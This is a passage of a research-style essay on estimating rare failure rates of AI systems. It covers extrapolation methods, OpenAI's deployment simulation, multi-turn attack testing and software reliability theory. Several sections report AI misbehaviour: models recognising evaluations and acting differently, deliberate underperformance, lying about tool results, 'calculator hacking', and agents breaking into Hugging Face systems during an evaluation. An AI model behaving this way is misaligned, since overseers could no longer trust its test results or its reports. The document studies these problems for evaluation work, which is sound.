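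The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. It also depends on an automatic judge to recognise harm. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. An unsafe copy of an agent may do real damage with its tools. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in an evaluation, so they prefer extrapolation.

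*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) examines much rarer outputs, but on an easier problem. It studies a tiny model that writes children's stories, and treats very hard-to-read text as the unwanted behaviour. A program cuts a finished story at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The program is more likely to keep the new version if that version is harder to read. It repeats this many times, gradually increasing the preference for difficult text. A correction like the one above then recovers the original probabilities.

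According to the conference's summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study completions estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens produced almost no completions in the tail. The extreme stories were mostly one syllable repeated dozens of times, which suggests that a filter counting repeated tokens could catch them with little compute. Dorman and colleagues caution that their tail estimates could still change substantially with longer runs, though they think the order of magnitude is right.

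Readability suits this technique because it changes gradually, so the program can move towards worse text in small steps. Most safety failures don't change gradually. For example, an answer either contains the missing step for a weapon or it doesn't. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that testers would first need a smoothly varying measure that correlates with the harm. Newer papers on estimating rare behaviour include *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

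### A proven minimum

All these estimates can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a figure that can't be too high. It treats a model's possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds one token with a known probability. Once the beginning of a reply is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. If a search finds one harmful opening with a probability of two in a million and a different one with a probability of three in a million, the probability of a harmful reply is at least five in a million. The algorithm uses the model's internal activity to choose which branches to explore. A poor choice wastes time and can leave the figure further below the true probability, but can't push it above.

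This is a lower bound for one fixed prompt to one model, covering replies up to a chosen length and counting as harmful whatever a given classifier or human judge labels harmful. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact form of the calculation behind the 3/n rule. That upper bound holds only with a stated level of confidence. They describe their framework as safety certification, but its only certain result is a minimum probability of harm. That minimum could justify holding back a release, and the framework supplies examples of harmful answers for further training, but neither can show that a model is safe enough.

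### Failures with no near misses

A more basic objection to forecasting from a test set is that if the sample contains no failures of a certain kind, there may be nothing to extrapolate from. Even a perfectly straight line through the results on the Lyon pharmacists' kilogram questions would give no forecast for questions in pounds.

Drawing the test set fairly from real use helps with common omissions like this one but not with very rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on a rare kind, no forecaster who sees only the common prompts can predict the failures on the rare kind.

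How damaging this is depends on how failures arise. Some attempts to extract dangerous information are similar to one another, and a slightly more persuasive version gets a slightly higher score. A straight line may fit those scores well. Other faults appear only when a prompt contains a specific trigger, such as an unusual unit, and testing without the trigger doesn't reveal them. The main experiments of Jones and colleagues were probably closer to the first case, because one model following one set of instructions wrote all the queries about a given substance. They acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

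The method has done worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but the result is a reason to doubt that forecasts will tend to overestimate the risk in ordinary use, as they did in the earlier experiments.

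*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, another ICML 2026 paper, helps to explain the different results. It finds that the method's forecasts are typically too high, unless the test set misses a rare kind of input with a high failure rate, in which case they can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum, who describe the same approach, attribute the high forecasts to how the method assigns rarities. It treats the top score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event, but on the logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that. High scores therefore look more common than they are, and the line climbs too quickly. The forecast is also too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

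Schwarzer and Niekum would rather have an accurate forecast and deliberately add a safety margin than rely on a forecast that is usually too high. Their reason is that the size of the excess depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't count on it as a margin.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Both papers propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, the developer repeatedly splits a large set of prompts at random into a small group, representing the test, and a large group, representing deployment. The straight-line method uses the small group to forecast the highest scores in the large one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error, which the papers call the forecastability loss.

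A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model this way without a safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error on new tests fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's score.

They tested this on a game in which a small language model must not reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than six, although it lowered the worst leak probability about as much as the new method did. In a second experiment,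 an agent crossed a grid that occasionally contained traps. The new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a higher score reduced it by a factor of 15. When the team also corrected the forecasts using past errors, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts badly damaged the model's replies. A gentler version left the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new test sets. The largest model in any of the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading systems.

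The remedy does not fully answer the objection, because the password game's training prompts included the same rare kind of attack that was missing from the small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum say they tried only new test sets of the kinds they had trained on. The training can make a model's response to a known rare attack easier to forecast from ordinary prompts, but a kind of failure nobody has thought of is missing from the training set too.

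Developers can search for such failures directly, by optimising prompts until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues note that this can turn up behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can still miss real problems if developers search in the wrong place. They also suggest continuing the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic. The forecast could then include a new kind of prompt soon after people started using it, and might give developers warning before the worst cases arrived. But if such a prompt had a high elicitation probability, the first users to send it could encounter the failure before the developer had any data to forecast from.

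## Tests that resemble real use, and how deployment still departs from them

The 3/n rule and the straight-line forecast both assume that the test set is representative, meaning that each kind of situation makes up about the same share of the tests as it does of real use. Sample size, the number of cases in the test set, is a separate matter.

The pharmacy assistant's fault with pounds causes one failure in 1,000 uses, and the questions that can trigger it make up 2% of real use. Testers who suspected the fault might make such questions 20% of their test, and would then measure a failure rate of one in 100, ten times too high. The Lyon pharmacists, who included none, would measure zero. In general, suppose situation i has share tᵢ in the tests and share dᵢ in real use, and the system fails in it with probability fᵢ. The measured failure rate will then be wrong, on average, by

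Σ (tᵢ − dᵢ) × fᵢ

The number of tests does not appear in this sum. A larger sample reduces the random scatter in the result but not this error, which statisticians call bias.

An unrepresentative test can still be useful. The testers who concentrate on pounds will find the fault sooner, and if they know that such questions make up 2% of use, they can reweight their result to get the right failure rate. The Lyon pharmacists can't do this because their test included no such questions.

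Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects its users, treats realistic scenarios, a matching test environment and a large enough sample as separate requirements. It suggests at least 100 items for complex tests with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simpler ones. If a model passed every item, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on its failure rate of about 3% with 100 items and 0.3% with 1,000. That bound would apply only to the mix of situations the items represent.

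### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in pre-release tests and in the real world. They give three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, do not measure what they are supposed to measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves with real users. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a general-purpose system might fail.

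The models fine-tuned to sound warm illustrate the second reason. Their extra errors barely showed in their benchmark scores, presumably because the benchmarks contained few situations in which a user held a mistaken belief. The researchers could measure the errors, so a better-chosen test could have caught them, but a larger version of the same benchmarks probably could not. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They don't give the share of answers that were unsafe, so the example shows that there is a gap between benchmark results and real use, but not how large it is.

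The gap also affects comparisons between models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when a company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The claim can be no sounder than those tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the specific settings tested.

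### Replaying past conversations

The most direct way to get representative test cases is to take them from real use. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations with its current model, strips out identifying information, and picks users' messages from them uniformly at random. It cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and the candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.

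An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each kind already tracked, a grading model with fixed instructions measures how often it occurs, and that rate becomes the forecast. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

If the pharmacy did this, its new assistant would answer the questions that parents asked last week. Testers wouldn't have to anticipate that parents might use pounds, because some of those parents would have done so.

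The study's 1.3 million conversations span four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 come from two weeks of real use of GPT-5.4, the newest of the four. The graders tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

Even this sample includes only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well keep their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, so the omitted conversations could differ in ways that matter for safety.

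### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, an older set of tests built from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The second was to assume that each rate would stay the same as it was under the previous model.

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. In the categories that the older tests also cover, a problem's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the older tests did so in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses were in the extremism category. Every model had scored zero unsafe answers on those tests, so they could not detect any change, while the real rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000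 replies. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older tests 9 times. The simulation therefore did better only on the larger changes, which matter most, and that result rests on 13 cases.

The size of a rate is harder to predict than whether it will rise or fall. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

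| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success, since it predicted a threefold increase that no one could have inferred from the previous model's record. Across 60 category-release pairs, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

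The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, and any method that reflects this will score well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Using the previous model's rates as forecasts gives about 0.87.

The team's own test gave a similar result. Before looking at the outcomes, the team preregistered a prediction that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that their simulation has a built-in bias that matters most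 when little has changed. This explanation is plausible, but a developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change.

The simulation also gave better numerical forecasts than the older tests in 6 of 9 categories. The team does not count this as confirmed, because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The team had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, though before any member had inspected the real rates.

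The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have given a rate only about three times too low. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations taken from its own deployment. Because these conversations came from the right period, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did come from the simulation. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from that used for the public, a problem it says it has since addressed. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

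This suggests that better engineering could make the forecasts considerably more accurate. It also shows that a representative test needs both real questions and the same software around the model as in deployment.

### Failures too rare to replay

Even a perfect simulation would reveal only the failures that occur in its sample of conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure at that rate would happen about 12,500 times a day.

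The limit for new kinds of misbehaviour is higher still, because the audit has to detect a pattern that nobody has described. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in their 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. If so, finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. There is little evidence for this assumption. The team showed afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, before the release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

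For rarer failures, the team proposes to oversample risky conversations, then reweight the results to reflect how often such conversations occur in real use. Extreme-value forecasts are another possibility. Neither method helps with a failure that only a new ability makes possible, because there would be no past conversations to oversample or extrapolate from.

### New tools, longer conversations and changed uses

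The mix of conversations changes even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions. The team had drawn its conversations from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but concluded that the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

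It also measured how an out-of-date sample affects forecasts. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An old sample therefore seems to become less useful gradually, as long as people keep using the model for roughly the same things.

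New abilities are a more abrupt change. If the pharmacy's next assistant is the first that can place orders, last month's conversations will contain none, so replaying them cannot reveal that it sometimes orders the adult strength. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be taken as evidence that the method still works after such a change.

Agents are harder to test realistically because an agent's next action may depend on the state of hundreds of files and websites, which the developer can rarely reconstruct exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead used another language model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding jobs by its own employees. The simulating model could consult the original job, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only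 copies of network services. A third model was then given a real job and a simulated one and tried to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. The simulated jobs evidently look real to a model, but they cannot reproduce an outside system's reaction if it is absent from the records and the simulating model would not predict it.

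Developers often test a model without the tools and surrounding software that its users will have. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that testing the bare model gives an inaccurate measure of how safe it will be as an agent. Developers can't predict the size of the difference from results in one format, so they can't test the bare model and apply a standard correction.

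Long conversations pose a similar problem. According to the November paper, as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Each question may look harmless, while the conversation as a whole reveals that the user means to exploit someone. Tests made of single prompts miss such failures. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

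Failing a whole conversation if any reply goes wrong is a much stricter standard than grading single replies. A model that went wrong in 1% of replies, independently each time, would fail 18% of conversations with 20 replies. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so anyone comparing test results needs to know which one a developer reports. Simulated users also only approximate real ones. In its guide to wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic asks researchers to say how the two may differ and to check simulated users against real usage where possible.

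Deployment simulation, by contrast, can use a long real conversation leading up to the chosen message, but the new model writes only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from having the model write several replies. Their method still leaves out how people would have responded to the new model's earlier answers, and how those responses would have changed the rest of the conversation.

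### Users who search for failures

The changes described so far are unintended, but some users look for failures on purpose. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic found spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups among those misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic described these as notable rather than typical cases, but a failure that helps such a user can matter far more than thousands of ordinary errors.

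Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who asks once will almost certainly not get it, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, the same chance that 10,000 tests have of catching it. After 30,000 attempts the chance is 95%. A program sending one request a second would make 10,000 attempts in under three hours, unless the company noticed and blocked it. A failure rate that looks low in testing can therefore offer little protection against someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds.

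Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate a user's chance of success. A user who sends near-copies of a prompt that the model always handles safely will keep failing, while one who learns from each refusal may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts.

How the failures are distributed also matters. If every prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, a user who succeeds once has to start again for the next forbidden answer. But if one prompt in 10,000 works every time, a user who finds it can reuse it and pass it on. Suppose such a prompt would turn up by chance once in 10 million messages, or 250 times a day in ChatGPT's 2025 traffic. If 1,000 people learned of it and each sent it ten times a day, there would be 10,000 more failures a day, making the failure rate about 40 times higher without any change to the model.

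A developer cannot detect this increase in conversations from before the discovery, however fairly it samples them. Adversarial tests, in which specialists search for failures, are better suited to this, but their results depend on how the specialists search. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models with about 30,000 single prompts and with nearly 7,000 attacks in which a simulated user kept trying over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed in a low single-digit percentage of the single-prompt tests and in nearly 25% of the multi-turn tests. The failure rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%.

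Repetition alone could produce increases of this size. If each attack on GPT-5.4 had a 2.8% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed about 25% of the time. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon's three models failed less often in the longer tests than in the single-prompt ones. The two tests must have put the models in different kinds of situations, and they also ranked the models differently. Turning on one model's reasoning mode roughly halved its failure rate in the longer tests. Every case was an attack, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use, but they show that a low failure rate against one kind of attacker can't be assumed to hold against another.

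### Tests that the model recognises

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model can distinguish it from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

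These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to. To study whether it also thinks about being tested while it works, the team had another model read its written reasoning. Statements that GPT-5.2 was being evaluated appeared in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests, 26.8% of runs in another, and 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as what a grader might want, was more common, appearing in 62% and 76% of runs in the same two groups and in 0.12% of real conversations.

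A model may recognise a test and still answer exactly as it would answer a customer. According to the model that read GPT-5.2's reasoning, thoughts about being tested affected decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployment, but this is one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A more direct experiment would compare a model's behaviour on the same task with and without signs of a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments.

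If a system behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, more test cases of the same kind do not help. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends an overdose once in 100,000 answers when it believes it is being tested, and once in 1,000 when it doesn't. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real questions for tests. It will then recommend an overdose about 20 times per million answers in testing and about 950 times per million in real use. With a million tests, the pharmacy would estimate the rate at somewhere between 12 and 31 in a million. With 100 million tests, it could narrow this to between 19 and 21, but the estimate would still be nearly 50 times too low for real use.

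OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that models have become increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, and asked how anyone could trust a model that behaves well only because it thinks it is in a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found some of its models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour in certain scenarios. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

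The bias can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. Agents without a test to pass would not have had that goal, though they might pursue a customer's goal in the same way.

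Developers try to remove the bias by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes such changes to a tool that tests models in invented multi-turn conversations. Replaying real conversations is more realistic still, because real users wrote the messages. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated deployment transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real transcripts.

However, that comparison was favourable because the replayed conversations came from GPT-5.2's own deployment. In a test before release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. GPT-5.2 also judged whether the transcripts looked real, and a more capable model might detect clues that it missed.

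## Why removing the failures found leaves the rare ones

Even a developer whose tests perfectly matched real use, and who fixed every failure they revealed, would tend to find common faults before rare ones, so the remaining faults would be mostly rare. A simple model from reliability engineering shows how fast these repairs lower the failure rate and how much of it remains.

### A system with many faults

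Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, treat a program as having N separate faults. Each fault has its own rate r, the probability that a randomly chosen use triggers it. They assume that developers notice and fully repair a fault the first time it causes a failure, that repairing one fault does not change the rates of the others, and that the mix of uses stays the same.

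A fault with rate r gets through t tests unseen with probability (1 − r)^t, which is about e^(−rt) when r is small. It adds r to the failure rate if it is still there and nothing if it has gone, so its expected contribution after t tests is r × e^(−rt). The expected failure rate of the whole system is the sum of these contributions:

Σ rᵢ × e^(−rᵢt)

Suppose a system starts with ten common faults and 1,000 rare ones. Each common fault causes one failure in 1,000 uses, like the pharmacy assistant's trouble with pounds, and each rare fault causes one in a million. If no use triggers two faults, the failure rate before testing is 0.011.

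| Tests so far | Common faults left | Rare faults left | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 999 | 0.0047 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 990 | 0.00099 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 980 | 0.00098 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 905 | 0.00090 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 368 | 0.00037 |

The first 10,000 tests almost certainly find all ten common faults and about ten of the rare ones, and repairing these cuts the failure rate by 91%. The next 10,000 tests find about ten more rare faults, and repairing those cuts the remaining failure rate by only 1%. If the developer then released the system and stopped repairing it, the 980 faults left would cause about 980,000 failures in a billion uses.

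### The most that N faults can leave behind

After t tests, very common faults have probably gone, and very rare ones add little to the failure rate even though they remain. The largest expected contribution comes from a fault somewhere in between. To find it, differentiate r × e^(−rt) with respect to r and set the result to zero:

e^(−rt) × (1 − rt) = 0

This gives r = 1/t, and a fault with that rate contributes 1/(et), or about 0.37/t. After 10,000 tests, for example, a fault with a rate of one in 10,000 contributes 37 in a million. A fault ten times as common contributes only 0.05 in a million, and one a hundred times rarer contributes 1 in a million. Since no fault can contribute more than 1/(et), N faults together leave an expected failure rate of at most

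N/(et)

The formula needs only the number of faults, not their rates, so a developer who can estimate N can calculate the limit before testing starts. The limit can be far too high. For the 1,010 faults in the example, it is 0.037 after 10,000 tests, which is more than the failure rate before any testing. After a million tests it is 0.00037, almost exactly the true figure, because most of the faults have the worst possible rate for that number of tests. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the limit would be too high by a factor of about four. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the rates follow a bell curve on that scale.

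Bishop and Bloomfield also checked the original limit against records of real programs. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the limit implied. One was far shorter, because a repair had introduced a new fault. A telephone switch sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the limit required, but did worse when the company installed it at new sites. These checks are weaker than forecasts would have been, because they based N on the faults already found, adding 50% for the telephone switch.

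Live use can reveal many more faults than testing. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a fault triggered by one in a million messages would cause about 2,500 failures a day. If OpenAI noticed and repaired each such fault at its first failure, few would last long. But users may not report a failure, or even recognise it. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if a fault has to cause d failures before anyone repairs it, the limit becomes d times higher. If only one failure in 1,000 led to a repair, the limit would be about 1,000 times higher. Repairing a fault after it causes a failure is also too late if even one failure is intolerable.

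### Diminishing returns in ordinary software

Littlewood and Strigini report test results for a command-and-control system. After the 40th failure, the program had run for a total of 6,380 seconds, and its expected time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 seconds, and the expected time was 1,054 seconds. Total test time had grown nearly 12-fold while the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, so the ratio between them rose from 22 to 70.

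This ratio is the test time multiplied by the failure rate, so in Bishop and Bloomfield's model it cannot exceed N/e. A ratio of 70 implies that the program started with at least 190 faults. By then the testers had seen 130 failures, so if the model fits, at least 60 faults remained. This is only one program, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen the same pattern in their own work. Their explanation is that as testing goes on, failures become harder to find and repairing each one improves reliability by less, and these two effects reinforce each other.

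Some faults in real software cause failures thousands of times more often than others. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 for nine IBM products. In every product, about a third of the faults would each cause a problem only once in 5,000 years of running, while faults of the most failure-prone type would each do so every 19 months. For the first product listed, these rates imply that the most failure-prone 1.9% of faults caused about two-thirds of all failures and that the least failure-prone third caused less than 1%.

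By Adams's figures, a single customer gets most of the benefit from a few repairs and may never encounter the rarest faults. But a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears twice a year across 10,000 machines.

Engineers have tried to avoid some of this testing with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the improvement so far and extend it. Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted line, each repair reduced it to about a quarter of its previous value. To reach the aircraft target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would have to find and repair 23 faults, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last fault they would need to repair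 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

These waits are shorter than the 1.14 million years life testing would take, but still far too long. Butler and Finelli's estimates are also optimistic, because they extended a line through six points across more than eleven orders of magnitude and assumed that every repair worked.

### Repairs that fail or add faults

Some repairs fail or introduce new faults. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examines repairs made after release to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled repairs were incorrect and affected users. Among repairs to faults involving the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect. In 27% of the incorrect repairs, the programmer had never worked on the affected files before. One bad repair can also lead to a series of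 others. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases in which an earlier change broke a feature and the repair accidentally broke something else.

A repair that does nothing wastes time, but one that adds a fault can make the system less reliable than before. Suppose a repair removes a fault with rate r and has probability q of adding a new one with average rate s. The expected change in the failure rate is then

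−r + q × s

Suppose that q is 20% and s is one in 100,000, so that each repair adds an expected two failures per million uses. Repairing one of the ten common faults in the earlier example is clearly worthwhile, because it removes 1,000 failures per million. Repairing one of the rare faults removes only one per million, so on average it adds more failures than it removes. The developer would do better to leave the rare faults alone, unless their consequences were unusually serious or the repairs could be made safer.

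Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large software systems levels off after a long history of repairs, when another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Bishop and Bloomfield are more optimistic about the long run. A fault added by a repair can contribute at most 1/(et), with t counted from the date of that repair. After enough further testing, the new fault matters no more than the one it replaced. But t is zero immediately after the repair, so the formula gives no limit then. Littlewood and Strigini emphasise this danger because even a short period with a serious new fault may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, the last repair is always recent.

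### How much a patched system inherits

Because a repair can make a program worse, tests of the old version are only partial evidence about the new one. For safety-critical software, Littlewood recommends the cautious rule of treating the repaired program as new and counting only its failure-free running since the last repair. By that rule, the Sizewell protection system would need another 4,600 failure-free tests after every repair for 99% confidence that it meets its target. A developer aiming for one failure in a billion uses would need another three billion failure-free uses, even for 95% confidence.

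IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, similarly accepts evidence from past use only if it concerns an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old evidence remains relevant. It is hard to decide how much that evidence should count.

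Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, provide a way to calculate this. If the old version's failure rate is p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected failure rate is at most

(1 − c) + c × p

Suppose p is one in a million and c is 99%. The limit is then just over one in 100, because in the other 1% of cases the new version might fail every time. Clean tests soon rule that out. After n clean tests, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1/n, for the same reason that a fault with that rate contributed most in the earlier calculation. On this pessimistic reasoning, about 3,700 clean tests bring the expected failure rate down to two in a million. An assessor who started from the uniform prior and ignored the old version would need about 500,000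 clean tests to reach the same rate.

The old evidence can therefore save much testing, but only if the assessor has good reason to trust the patch. If confidence in the patch is 80% instead of 99%, the number of clean tests needed rises from 3,700 to about 84,000. Salako and colleagues point out that this confidence can be no higher than the record of similar repairs supports. An assessor who knew only the record of repairs to operating systems could hardly claim 99%, although some of the incorrect repairs may still have left the system better than before. A language-model developer would need a comparable record for its own patches.

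Even if an assessor is certain that a patch has improved a system, they cannot simply carry over their old beliefs about its failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues show that updating those beliefs with failure-free tests of the new version gives results that are too optimistic, because an improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. A system that fails once in 100 uses has almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests. If a patch reduces its failure rate to one in 1,000, it will pass them all 37% of the time.

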